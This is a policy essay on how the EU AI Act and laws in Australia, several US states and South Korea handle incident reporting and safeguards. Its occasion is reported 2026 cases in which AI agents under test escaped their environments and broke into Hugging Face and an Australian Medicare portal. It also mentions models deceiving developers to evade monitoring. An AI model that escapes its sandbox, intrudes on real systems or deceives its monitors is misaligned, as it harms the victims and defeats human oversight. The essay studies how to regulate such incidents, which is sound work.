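Bot Mutiny, citing a Euronews report of 14 October, says OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the requests. Both had volunteered documents about the summer's break-ins, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the requests in two speeches that month. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most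 advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, including whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. These topics match those Mondaq lists for August, so the October news was probably the recipients' names, not a second round of requests.

Australia had no such power. The Signals Directorate contacted OpenAI on 16 September and the next day helped arrange a call with the company's security team in San Francisco for 22 September. If OpenAI had declined the call, the government could have complained publicly or asked the police to look for a crime, but no AI law allowed it to demand the documents.

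It is harder to say how much pressure the Commission is applying. Hardwareluxx notes that the Commission can send a simple request or adopt a formal decision, and that nobody has said which the two companies received. Any answers they have given are confidential. By mid-October the Commission had found no breach of the Act and imposed no penalty. It also had political reasons for caution. Soares reports that Donald Trump had threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law.

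### Whether the Act reaches a model still under test

The break-ins happened during tests, and at least one of the models involved had never been on sale. The Act exempts tests that take place before a model reaches the market, so Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the law covers a model that escapes from its test environment.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought that its drafters never imagined agents escaping during tests, and that it was a stretch to treat an escape as the company putting the agent into service.

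An anonymous Commission official agreed with part of this. According to Bot Mutiny, the official said that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The official's point about the limits of the exemption is reasonable. OpenAI designed a test of hacking skills in an isolated environment, and the design did not include an attack on Hugging Face's real servers. It would be odd if a company could call anything its model did, anywhere, "testing" because the activity began in a test. Article 55 also offers some support, since it requires providers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use.

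But the Act covers a model based on whether a provider has placed it on the market, not on the official's criterion, and an escape is not an offer to customers. The comparison with a virus is a reason to regulate such tests, but it doesn't show that this law already does. Hardwareluxx mentions another argument for applying the Act, that the exemption does not cover testing under real-world conditions. That doesn't fit very well either, because the Act uses that term for a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose.

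The answer may differ from one model to another. The Next Web reports that OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face attack mainly on an internal research model that it never released, and Scannell's argument is strongest for that model. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had apparently already released it. If it was on sale in Europe, the exemption for models that have not reached the market would not help OpenAI much. The next escape might involve only unreleased models, in which case the Commission would have to rebut Scannell's argument.

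It may also have to prove the effect on the EU market. Bot Mutiny, again relying on Euronews, says the attack affected customers in the EU. Hardwareluxx says the attack left other customers' models and datasets on Hugging Face untouched. Both could be true, but a court would want to know how many Europeans the attack harmed and how.

The Commission does not need to resolve this dispute to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how they secure and test the other powerful models they sell in the EU. The dispute would become important if the Commission tried to fine OpenAI for failing to prevent or report an escape by an unreleased model.

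Australia would gain little even if the Commission won. The official reads the Act as applying because an escaped model has affected the EU market, and a break-in at a Medicare statistics portal has no evident effect there. Brussels would hear about more incidents, but the duty might still not cover a similar attack on an Australian agency.

### What Australia's parliament heard

OpenAI and Anthropic appeared before the Australian Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in early October. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised for the Medicare breach and described new internal measures against misbehaving agents. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* later reported that both companies told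 parliament they would welcome a law requiring them to report break-ins by their agents.

In mid-September OpenAI had already announced its own framework for disclosing cases in which its models act in unintended ways. According to an email in the Australian documents, OpenAI said it would publish within six business days if an incident was ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needed a minor investigation. If the company had applied those limits to the Medicare case, counting from 12 August, it would have published by 20 or 28 August. Australia would have had at least 13 more days to fix its server, and every other government could have read the same notice. But OpenAI might have said that the case needed more than a minor investigation, and it can change the framework at any time.

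A state that has been notified of a breach may not want other states to be notified. Australian officials themselves had reservations about prompt publication. On 18 September, when the minister's office was worried that OpenAI might go public, the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia wrote that he would ask the company to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. This is understandable, because his staff were still checking what the agent had done and repairing the code. But agencies in other countries might have been running equally vulnerable portals, and they would also have had to wait for information about the breach.

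The government ordered a rapid review and in November accepted all its recommendations. AI companies would have to immediately report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour by their models, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend. A new regulator could evaluate models and impose penalties. If the final law requires reports of misaligned behaviour even when it causes no serious harm, it would be broader than the AI Act on this point and could cover an incident like the one involving the German wiki. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Computertrends notes that until it passes, companies can decide for themselves whether to disclose break-ins by their agents.

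## Whether safeguards adopted for Europe also apply elsewhere

Australia learned late of the break-in to its Medicare portal, but Australians who use ChatGPT may still benefit from safeguards that OpenAI adopts to comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer usually trains one large model and sells it worldwide, so if the Act makes that model safer, users outside Europe get the safer model too.

The main reason to expect safeguards adopted for Europe to apply elsewhere is that obeying the strictest regulator everywhere would be cheaper than making a separate model for other markets. The Seattle company needs 100,000 chips for 145 days to train its model. Training a second model with fewer safeguards for customers outside Europe would occupy the same chips for another 145 days, and the company would then have two models to test, secure and update.

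The argument is weaker for safeguards that a developer adds after training, because the developer can vary filters and account checks by country without changing the model.

### Bradford's five conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect". She argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the EU can export its rules without help from international institutions or other states. In a 2021 interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, she listed five conditions for such power and said that a jurisdiction must meet all of them.

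The first is a market too large for companies to give up. The EU has about 450 million consumers, and the big American developers clearly want them. But a shortage of chips can make any one market less important, because a company that already has more customers than it can serve loses less by giving up some of them. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped selling its $200 subscription to new customers because demand for its GPT-6 Astra model was straining its systems (Constantin, *OpenAI pauses $200 ChatGPT Pro sign-ups as Astra demand strains its systems*, 2026).

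Bradford's second condition is regulatory capacity, meaning institutions with the powers and expertise to enforce the rules. The Commission now has strong powers, but reporters disagree about when it can use them. In August, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission could evaluate models before release. A month later, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it could do so only once a model is on the market, which fits Article 92 better. The difference matters outside Europe because a developer that launches everywhere on the same day can release a model in Kenya before the Commission has tested it.

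The rules must also be stricter than those in other countries, or companies would have nothing to change. The AI Act is stricter than most laws, but Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, finds that it "remains very procedural". The Act requires developers to assess and reduce risks but doesn't specify which requests a model must refuse. A company that was already careful could comply by writing more documents, without changing its product.

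Fourth, the rule's target must be unable to move away. Bradford contrasts capital, which can leave a strict jurisdiction, with consumers, who stay where they are. The Seattle company could move its head office to Singapore and would still need to obey the Act to sell in France. But it can train and test its models anywhere, and the July break-ins happened during tests. The Act therefore controls the sale much more firmly than it controls some of the most dangerous work.

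The last condition is that the company can't easily divide its supply between markets. According to Bradford, this condition does the most to explain why companies follow one rule worldwide in some cases and not in others. The obstacle to dividing supply may be:

- legal, as with a global merger, which companies cannot complete country by country;
- technical, when a company can't separate its service by market;
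- economic, when separation is possible but sacrifices too many savings of scale.

Reputation can have the same effect, since some companies don't want to tell customers elsewhere that they matter less than Europeans.

Microsoft's cloud service Foundry offered the AI model Astra in European regions such as France Central only as a "global deployment", according to Constantin, so any of Microsoft's data centres might process a French customer's request. European buyers who wanted their data to stay in the EU could not pay for that option. Astra's safeguards could still differ by country, because a filter can check where a customer's account is registered, regardless of which data centre processes the request.

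### What researchers predicted in 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung examined the Commission's original proposal for the Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They expected companies to offer some EU-compliant products worldwide, especially where compliance required "early forking", a change to a basic feature early in development, because a company that forks early has to maintain two sets of technology in parallel. They thought rules on risk management, record-keeping, robustness and cybersecurity were among the most likely to spread this way.

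The proposal did not yet set separate duties for general-purpose models, which the two researchers called foundation models. They thought a Brussels effect was likely for some of these models, depending on how large the market for high-risk uses became, whether the final Act covered general-purpose AI, and whether compliance required changes as early as the main training.

The Act ended up covering these models. But its high-risk rules have been delayed, so for now customers have less reason to demand a model that helps them comply. The duties for models mostly concern testing, reporting and reducing risk, which a developer can often do without changing the main training. The mechanism that Siegmann and Anderljung considered strongest therefore applies to only some of the Act's safeguards.

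Many people treat the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as the model case of European safeguards spreading abroad. A student thesis found that 58% of popular websites gave American users both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it elsewhere. That is a large effect for a foreign law, but about two in five of those sites did not give Americans both rights.

Alex Engler was more doubtful in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also from 2022. He distinguished connected platforms from software built for one place. LinkedIn's algorithms learn from a worldwide network of users, so a change made for Europe tends to affect everyone. But a company that builds separate hiring models for separate countries would probably follow the Act only for the European ones. Engler warned that the company might test the others less carefully if there were no prospect of inspection.

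A chatbot like ChatGPT falls between these cases. Its users may all share the same model, as on a platform, but one person's conversation doesn't depend on another's. OpenAI could filter questions less strictly in Kenya than in France without French users noticing. Under Engler's distinction, the model itself would probably be the same everywhere, but the safeguards around it may or may not be.

The evidence since then is thin. In August 2025, Crum thought it was too early to say whether the Act was setting the global standard, and found the first signs less encouraging than EU policymakers may have hoped. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, gives a more optimistic view. It cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies, in which nearly half of those that mentioned the Act in their disclosures were based outside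 the EU. But such a company might mention the Act only because it sells in the EU, without applying the Act's safeguards elsewhere. The article also notes that some American firms responded to earlier EU rules by redesigning only their European services.

### Training, tests and security

Decisions about the main training are the hardest to confine to Europe. If the Seattle company removes detailed papers on dangerous viruses from its training data, the model will know less about those viruses in every country. To give customers elsewhere a model with that knowledge, the company would have to train a second one or add the material back later.

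Refusals are easier to vary. Developers normally train a model to refuse dangerous requests in a later stage that needs much less computing power than the main training. If that stage took 1% as long as the Seattle company's main run, training a second version with weaker refusals would take about a day and a half on the same chips. The company would also have to test both versions, which might cost more than the training.

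The results of tests for dangerous capabilities mostly apply everywhere. If testers in Seattle find that a model can help someone plan an attack on a water plant, the finding is as true in Nairobi as in Berlin. But the developer can still save money by leaving out tests that matter only outside Europe, such as those in Swahili. It could also discover a danger and act on it only in Europe.

A developer that takes its security duty under Article 55 seriously has to protect every copy of a model's weights, not only those in Europe. A thief who copies the weights from a poorly guarded server in Texas can use them against a bank in Milan or Mombasa, however well a server near Dublin is guarded. Affected states outside Europe therefore gain as much from this protection as Europe does.

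### Filters and limits on access

Output filters are separate programs that check a model's answers before the user sees them. A developer can switch them on or off for each customer, much as Anthropic varies safeguards between Fable and Mythos.

Companies also vary filters by country. In January 2026 the social network X, under pressure over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, announced two restrictions. The first, which applied to all users, stopped the Grok account on X from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The second blocked the generation of such images of real people, but only in places where they were illegal.

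A developer has some reason to remove filters where no law requires them, because each filter uses computing power and sometimes blocks harmless requests, which annoys paying customers. A security engineer in São Paulo, for example, might well prefer a service with fewer filters.

A filter that covers only European accounts would not protect Europe from dangers that cross borders. A criminal in Brazil could use the unfiltered service to attack a hospital in Lyon, and a criminal in Lyon could get the same access by pretending to be in Brazil. The Act's duty to reduce systemic risks covers risks from a model's use and isn't expressly limited to users in the Union. The AI Office could therefore reasonably object to a Europe-only filter against hacking. No court seems to have tested this reading, but if it is right, a company faces something like the legal obstacle to dividing supply that Bradford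 describes.

The company could still drop a filter against fake election messages in Swahili, since the Act hardly covers dangers that stay outside Europe.

Limits on access work in much the same way. A developer can easily refuse accounts by country. But if the Seattle company vetted only its European customers before letting them use a hacking model, attackers would sign up from another country.

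OpenAI seems to have varied access to Astra's capabilities by type of customer. Both versions of the model block the most advanced cyber capabilities, according to Constantin, and The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* says that only a small set of trusted security defenders can use them. Neither report mentions weaker restrictions outside Europe, which suggests that the safeguard applies worldwide. But OpenAI imposed it after Astra crossed a threshold in the company's own safety policy, so little of the credit belongs to the EU.

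### Why reports are easier to withhold

A company can keep an incident report within Europe without any engineering, by sending it only to the EU's AI Office. Applying access limits only in Europe is nearly as easy, but a company has a reason to extend those, since attackers can move to whichever country is least protected. It has no similar reason to send its report to, for example, the Kenyan government. Another recipient would mean more questions, perhaps a lawsuit, and one more place from which the report could leak.

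After the July break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed Brussels but apparently not Canberra.

Some of the work behind an incident report still helps people outside Europe. To report incidents on time, a developer has to keep records of what its models do and have staff who check them. In a Brookings article, Engler expected that developers might keep such logs for all customers, because a logging system is easy to extend once it exists. If better monitoring helped OpenAI stop a misbehaving agent within an hour, an Australian agency could avoid a break-in without being told about the incident.

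A company cannot confine a published document to one market. By 7 August 2026, researchers had found 39 of the training-data summaries that the Act requires, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin. AIAL thought that 20 more were missing. Anyone outside Europe can read the 39 published summaries, so the suggestion that safeguards spread where information does not is right only about confidential reports.

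| Measure | How easily a firm can confine it to the EU | Reason to extend it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data | Very hard; it would probably need a second model | Cost of training twice |
| Trained refusals | Fairly easy | Cost of testing two versions; attackers abroad |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Hard, except for tests of local dangers | The results apply to the shared model |
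| Security of the weights | Very hard | One theft exposes everyone |
| Output filters | Easy | Attackers abroad; reputation |
| Limits on access | Easy | Attackers abroad |
| Confidential incident reports | Very easy | Little, unless another law requires them |
| Published summaries | Impossible | None needed |

### Late, reduced and withheld releases

Companies have sometimes separated the European market from others by not releasing products there at all. The best data on this come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK.

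The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each delay or non-release. They counted 68 cases, apparently combining the EU and UK figures, and tentatively attributed 56 to regulation. The main barrier was data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or prevented any release. Nine cases had other primary causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

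According to Euronews (2026), however, companies often cite the AI Act, alongside data protection law and the Digital Markets Act (an EU competition law for large platforms), to explain why a product is late in Europe. Companies may know their own reasons better than outside researchers do, but they also have an interest in blaming laws they want to weaken.

About 26% of Meta's releases were late or missing in the EU, the highest rate in the GovAI study. In 2024 Meta refused to release a version of its Llama model in the EU that could handle images as well as text, but planned to offer it in Britain, which has similar data protection laws, according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* attributes such differences to tougher enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models.

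When Meta released those Llama models later that year, the licence excluded people and companies based in the EU, though it let Europeans use finished products that contained the models. Meta could offer the weights to everyone else without satisfying European regulators, so in this case EU law changed who could build with the models but gave people elsewhere no new protection.

Sometimes a company holds back only part of a product. Europeans waited 71 days for the web app of Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model in the study's index, but European developers could use the model through Anthropic's API as soon as Americans could. Meta's chatbot arrived in the EU in March 2025, about 18 months after its American launch. It offered only text chat there, while Americans could already use it to make images.

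The GovAI study measures when models arrived, not whether the European versions had stronger filters. Still, 89% of releases reached the EU on time, and in the first five months of 2026 companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model there. Developers now seem to prefer launching one product everywhere, which gives European safeguards a better chance of spreading than Meta's record suggests. Access to the most dangerous models is less even, and the researchers think US national security concerns may now be the greater barrier to European access.

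The researchers' data end before the Commission could fine anyone under the Act's rules for models. According to Figueiredo (2026), they warned that enforcement could create new barriers.

### Less-tested versions in other markets

A strict European rule could make people elsewhere less safe for a time. Suppose the Seattle company wants to launch in October but needs until December to finish the tests for its model report. It could launch in the United States, India and Kenya in October and in the EU in December. Customers in Nairobi would use the less-tested version for two months before Europeans got one with the early faults fixed.

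Google launched its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but did not offer it in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator asked for more information. The regulator said Google had made changes before the European launch, including better explanations and controls for users. Americans and Britons had already been using the earlier version for almost four months.

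There is little sign so far that developers do this with tests for catastrophic risk. The companies that would gain most from launching early abroad also sell a great deal in Europe, where competitors could win customers during the delay. The Code of Practice also reduces the temptation by allowing extra time for the full model report.

A smaller company with few European customers might instead launch everywhere except the EU, see whether anything went wrong, and write its model report only if the European market later seemed worth the effort.

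### How much the Act has changed

Even if a developer applies the same safeguards everywhere, the Act may not have caused them. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023 and Google published its own in May 2024, all before the Act became law. These frameworks base safeguards mainly on what a model can do and generally don't distinguish between customers in different countries.

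In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection for the weights and new filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It added these safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached a danger threshold in its own policy. The EU AI Act's safety duties would not apply for more than two months. Anthropic may have been preparing for them, since legislators had agreed on the Act in 2023, but its policy had called for such measures before that agreement.

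Commercial motives can also explain some limits on access. According to Mondaq, until recently developers usually restricted their best models for commercial reasons, keeping them for premium or strategic customers.

American law has since become another reason developers adopt safeguards that reach people outside Europe. California requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents to state authorities, and eTrade for all describes the California law as the first enforceable American system aimed at the most powerful models. Even without the EU's AI Act, OpenAI would therefore have to publish a safety framework, which Kenyans can also read.

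The Act's clearest effect is on documentation. Companies probably would not have produced the training-data summaries or the model reports for the AI Office without it. Its effect on the safeguards themselves is harder to see and may come later. A developer can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever a competitor gets ahead, but under the Act it would have to defend weaker safeguards to the AI Office or offer them only outside Europe. If maintaining separate versions is too much trouble, the Act would also protect Kenyans from a change that Anthropic's or OpenAI's own policy might have allowed.

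Researchers could partly test whether safeguards adopted for Europe also apply elsewhere by sending each model the same dangerous requests from accounts in Paris and Nairobi, in English and Swahili, and comparing the answers. They could repeat the test after a developer changes its safety policy. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison yet.

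## Which other states could impose the same duty

A developer can send its confidential reports to Brussels and nowhere else, so other governments may have to demand reports of their own. If every affected state could do this, a notification treaty would matter much less. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea have passed laws that require developers of very large models to report to them, but most countries would find it harder to do the same.

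### Three American states

California's SB 53 came first. The governor signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), developers must publish a framework for managing risks, post a report before releasing a new model, send risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents.

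New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, although Illinois' rules on frameworks and independent audits start a year later. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls these laws and California's a de facto national standard. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, finds less uniformity, noting that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident while California gives them 15 days. A developer can satisfy both by meeting the shorter deadline.

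All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The Seattle company would pass the EU's threshold after about 2.9 days of training and this one after about 29 days. The heavier duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Foreign developers can fall under these laws too. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that California's law covers entities that "trained or initiated the training" of such models, a definition that does not depend on where they are based. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the final text of the RAISE Act, applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". It would therefore cover a firm in Paris if New Yorkers used its model.

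New York's wording can also cover a model that nobody has sold. Suppose the Seattle company finishes training in late July 2027, and engineers in its Manhattan office start using the model in August. Large developers must normally send New York a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, so the state might learn of the model before its release on 1 October. If the company had no staff in New York, the state would probably receive nothing until October. Brussels should already have received its early notice in January, which none of the American laws requires.

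They give outsiders more information on the day of release. By then, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. It must also list the languages the model supports, so an official in Nairobi could check for Swahili. The developer can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, but must describe and justify each removal as far as those concerns allow.

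New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk without saying where the victims must be. The threshold is the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. If a model carried out a cyberattack on its own, without meaningful human oversight, and opened the gates of the dam in Laos, the drowned villagers would count toward the threshold. If a criminal directed the attack step by step, they probably would not. By contrast, the AI Act covers misuse by people but ties the risk to the EU.

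The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow as well. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they cause death, bodily injury or harm at the catastrophic level. The Medicare break-in would not have qualified on those grounds. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

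### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) says the law applies to AI systems outside the country if they affect users or markets inside it. The computing threshold is again 10^26 operations, but the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government summary, lists other criteria too, such as whether the system uses state-of-the-art technology and could broadly affect fundamental rights.

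Developers of these systems must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative to submit these results if its total revenue was at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, its revenue from AI services was at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million), or it has a million daily users in Korea.

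IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* calls the framework "largely an empty shell" and argues that these conditions exempt all but the largest technology companies. That view of the conditions seems too harsh, because meeting any one of them is enough to trigger the duty, and a company with $6.6 million in AI revenue is not one of the largest. Digital Today reports that OpenAI has said it will comply with the duty to name a representative.

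The criticism is fairer about penalties. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists the grounds for a fine: failing to tell users about AI, failing to name a representative, and disobeying a corrective order. A company that failed to submit its safety results would therefore face a fine only if it ignored an order to correct this. The ministry has also put off most fines for at least a year.

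| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | South Korea AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations, plus other criteria |
| Foreign firms | No exemption evident | Covered if the model is developed, deployed or operating partly in the state | No exemption; large developers must file a statement before operating there | Covered if the system affects Korean users or markets |
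| Reports to the state | Risk assessments; incidents | Summaries of internal risks; incidents | Summaries of internal risks; incidents; redacted audits | Results of safety measures |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; Attorney General for incidents and audits | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | A draft ministry notice sets time limits |
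| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | About $20,000 |
| Date of effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 | 22 January 2026; most fines deferred |

### Whether these states can share what they learn

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets officials pass incident reports to the state's legislature, governor and agencies, and to the federal government. California's list of recipients is much the same. Neither list includes foreign governments, so Kenya would depend on the federal government to forward a report.

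New York has more freedom than the Commission to share reports. Its office may send incident reports and summaries of internal risks to "other governmental entities", which the law does not define. A court might limit the term to American bodies, because the law protects a forwarded report only from disclosure under New York's own public-records rules, which do not bind foreign governments. But the wording does not exclude foreign governments, and New York, unlike the Commission under Article 78(5), does not need a confidentiality arrangement first.

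A foreign authority might hear directly from the developer. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, New York and Illinois require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, including any police or public safety agency "with jurisdiction". For a danger in Nairobi, that could mean the Kenyan police, though the developer might argue that telling the FBI was enough. The duty applies only once an event meets the definition of a critical safety incident, but the AI Act has no comparable duty.

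The American laws do not accept compliance with the EU's rules in place of their own. New York may accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, but developers must then send the state a copy of each report when they send it to the federal authorities. Illinois can accept federal rules in place of its whole Act if they also require independent audits. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have treated a developer as compliant with part of its requirements if the developer agreed to be bound by the safety rules adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act. That bill does not seem to have become law.

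### How many legislatures have copied the EU

No legislature outside Europe seems to have adopted the EU's full set of duties for general-purpose models, which includes early notice to a regulator and fines based on worldwide turnover. Most published counts of countries following the EU concern the AI Act as a whole rather than these duties. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a think tank in Washington, found that Peru had passed laws echoing the Act and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, but Canada's bill had already lapsed in January 2025. Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* gives Chile as another example of a legislature following the EU's approach.

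Bologa also mentions Norway, which is incorporating the Act into its own law. Norway belongs to the European Economic Area, which extends much of the EU's internal market to its members, so this is closer to joining the EU's market than to copying its rules from outside.

The American states mostly copied each other. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, and Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it if it was changed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the changes brought it into line with California's law. Illinois then used both laws as models. South Korea borrowed the EU's language about risk and transparency, according to CEPA, but not its heavy inspection requirements before launch. Other legislatures have therefore adopted the idea that the largest developers should report to a government,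 but with lighter duties and far smaller fines.

### How much a market can demand

For a provider with worldwide revenue of $60 billion a year, New York's maximum penalty of $3 million equals about 26 minutes of revenue, and South Korea's fine equals about ten seconds. Such fines may be enough when a duty costs little to meet and the company already produces most of the documents. California has a further advantage because several of the largest developers have their headquarters there and could not easily leave.

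A country that wants to impose a more expensive duty has to rely on what its market is worth to the provider. Suppose three countries account for 15%, 1% and 0.05% of the provider's revenue, or $9 billion, $600 million and $30 million a year. Each demands its own safety tests and reports, in its own language and with local staff, which costs the provider $40 million a year per country.

In the smallest market, the duty costs more than the provider's entire revenue, so the provider leaves. The other two markets are still worth keeping, even on the table's assumption that the provider keeps only half its revenue after the cost of serving customers.

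| Share of world revenue | Annual revenue | Profit before the duty | Profit after the duty | Years of original profit needed to pay a $1.8 billion fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $9 billion | $4.5 billion | $4.46 billion | 0.4 |
| 1% | $600 million | $300 million | $260 million | 6 |
| 0.05% | $30 million | $15 million | A loss of $25 million | 120 |

The last column uses the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover, which for this provider is $1.8 billion. In the largest market the provider would pay, because it could earn the money back there in about five months. In the middle market it would probably close its local office and refuse to pay. The government could seize whatever money and equipment remained in the country but would struggle to collect the rest abroad, so the fine would not deter the provider much.

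The middle country could do better with a smaller fine. A $100 million fine would exceed the $40 million the provider would spend on complying, and the provider would still want to keep a market that earns it $300 million a year. So countries with medium-sized markets can impose quite demanding duties if they choose the penalty sensibly. No fine would help the smallest country, since the provider is better off leaving than complying.

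But the smallest country could ask for less. Following New York's rule about copies, it could let the provider comply with another jurisdiction's reporting rules and send it a copy of the reports. If redacting and sending existing reports cost $100,000 a year, even a market worth $15 million in profit would easily justify the expense. If 190 countries each imposed a separate duty costing $40 million a year, the total would be $7.6 billion a year, compared with $19 million for copies.

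The provider might refuse to send copies anyway, because they could leak and because every other small country would then ask for the same. If the provider left, the country's hospitals and businesses would lose a useful product.

### American trade pressure

A government that regulates American developers also risks retaliation from the United States. In February 2025 Donald Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and rules that he considered unfair to American technology companies. In a joint statement that August, the EU and the United States promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". A few days later Trump threatened more tariffs and limits on American chip exports for countries that kept such taxes and regulations. In December the US Trade Representative named European companies, including the AI developer Mistral, that could face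 fees or restrictions.

Most of this trade pressure was about digital taxes and the EU's rules for online platforms. The US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission in April 2025 to oppose the draft Code of Practice for AI models, but the Commission published the Code that July. The duties for models then began on schedule, and the 2026 amendments left them almost intact. The Commission also quickly sent its first information requests. So there is little public evidence that trade pressure has weakened the rules for general-purpose models, though it could still affect choices that outsiders cannot see, such as whether officials recommend a fine.

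A smaller economy would find the same threats harder to ignore. Suppose a country sells $5 billion of goods a year to the United States, and Washington adds a 10% tariff in retaliation for an AI reporting law. If sales stayed the same, the tariff would come to $500 million a year. Clothing factories and coffee growers would bear part of that cost, which few finance ministers would accept in exchange for a report on an AI model.

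South Korea has already faced some pressure over its digital rules. In a joint fact sheet with the United States in November 2025, it promised not to discriminate against American companies in its laws on digital services. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (September 2025), the Washington think tank ITIF asked the Korean parliament to change the AI Basic Act, objecting to "blunt regulatory triggers" and warning against distorting competition. Neither document shows that Korea kept its fines low because of American pressure, and CEPA describes the law as part of a plan to build up Korean AI companies.

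American states don't face tariffs, but the federal government can challenge their laws in other ways. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to fight state AI laws in court. New York enacted the RAISE Act the same month, and Illinois enacted its law the following July. Congress could override all three state laws, and foreign readers would then lose the published reports unless the federal law required something similar.

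### Whether small states could act together

Twenty countries that each account for 0.05% of the provider's revenue together account for 1%. If each imposed its own duty at $40 million, the provider would have to spend $800 million to keep $300 million in profit, so it would leave. If they agreed on one set of tests, one report and one office to receive it, the cost might fall to about $40 million, and the provider would have good reason to stay. Three of these countries would be just enough to justify that cost, since the provider's combined profit from them would be $45 million.

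Small states already bargain jointly in other fields. Countries in the Eastern Caribbean have bought medicines together since the 1980s to get better prices than each could alone. A regional body such as the East African Community could try bargaining jointly for AI reports, and its members could also share engineers.

Keeping the group together would be difficult. The provider could offer one member a data centre or cheap access for its schools if that member dropped the rule. Members would also need to agree on who could read the reports and how to protect them, because the provider would judge the whole group by its least careful ministry. In effect, the members would be making a small treaty, but unlike an ordinary notification treaty, it would not need the consent of the developer's home state.

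### A model never offered in the country

If criminals abroad robbed a bank in Seoul using a model that nobody sells in South Korea, the Korean government could argue that the model had affected its market and that its law therefore applied. But a provider with no customers, staff or money in Korea could ignore the government's orders. American courts generally do not enforce foreign fines, so Korea could not easily collect one from a provider in California.

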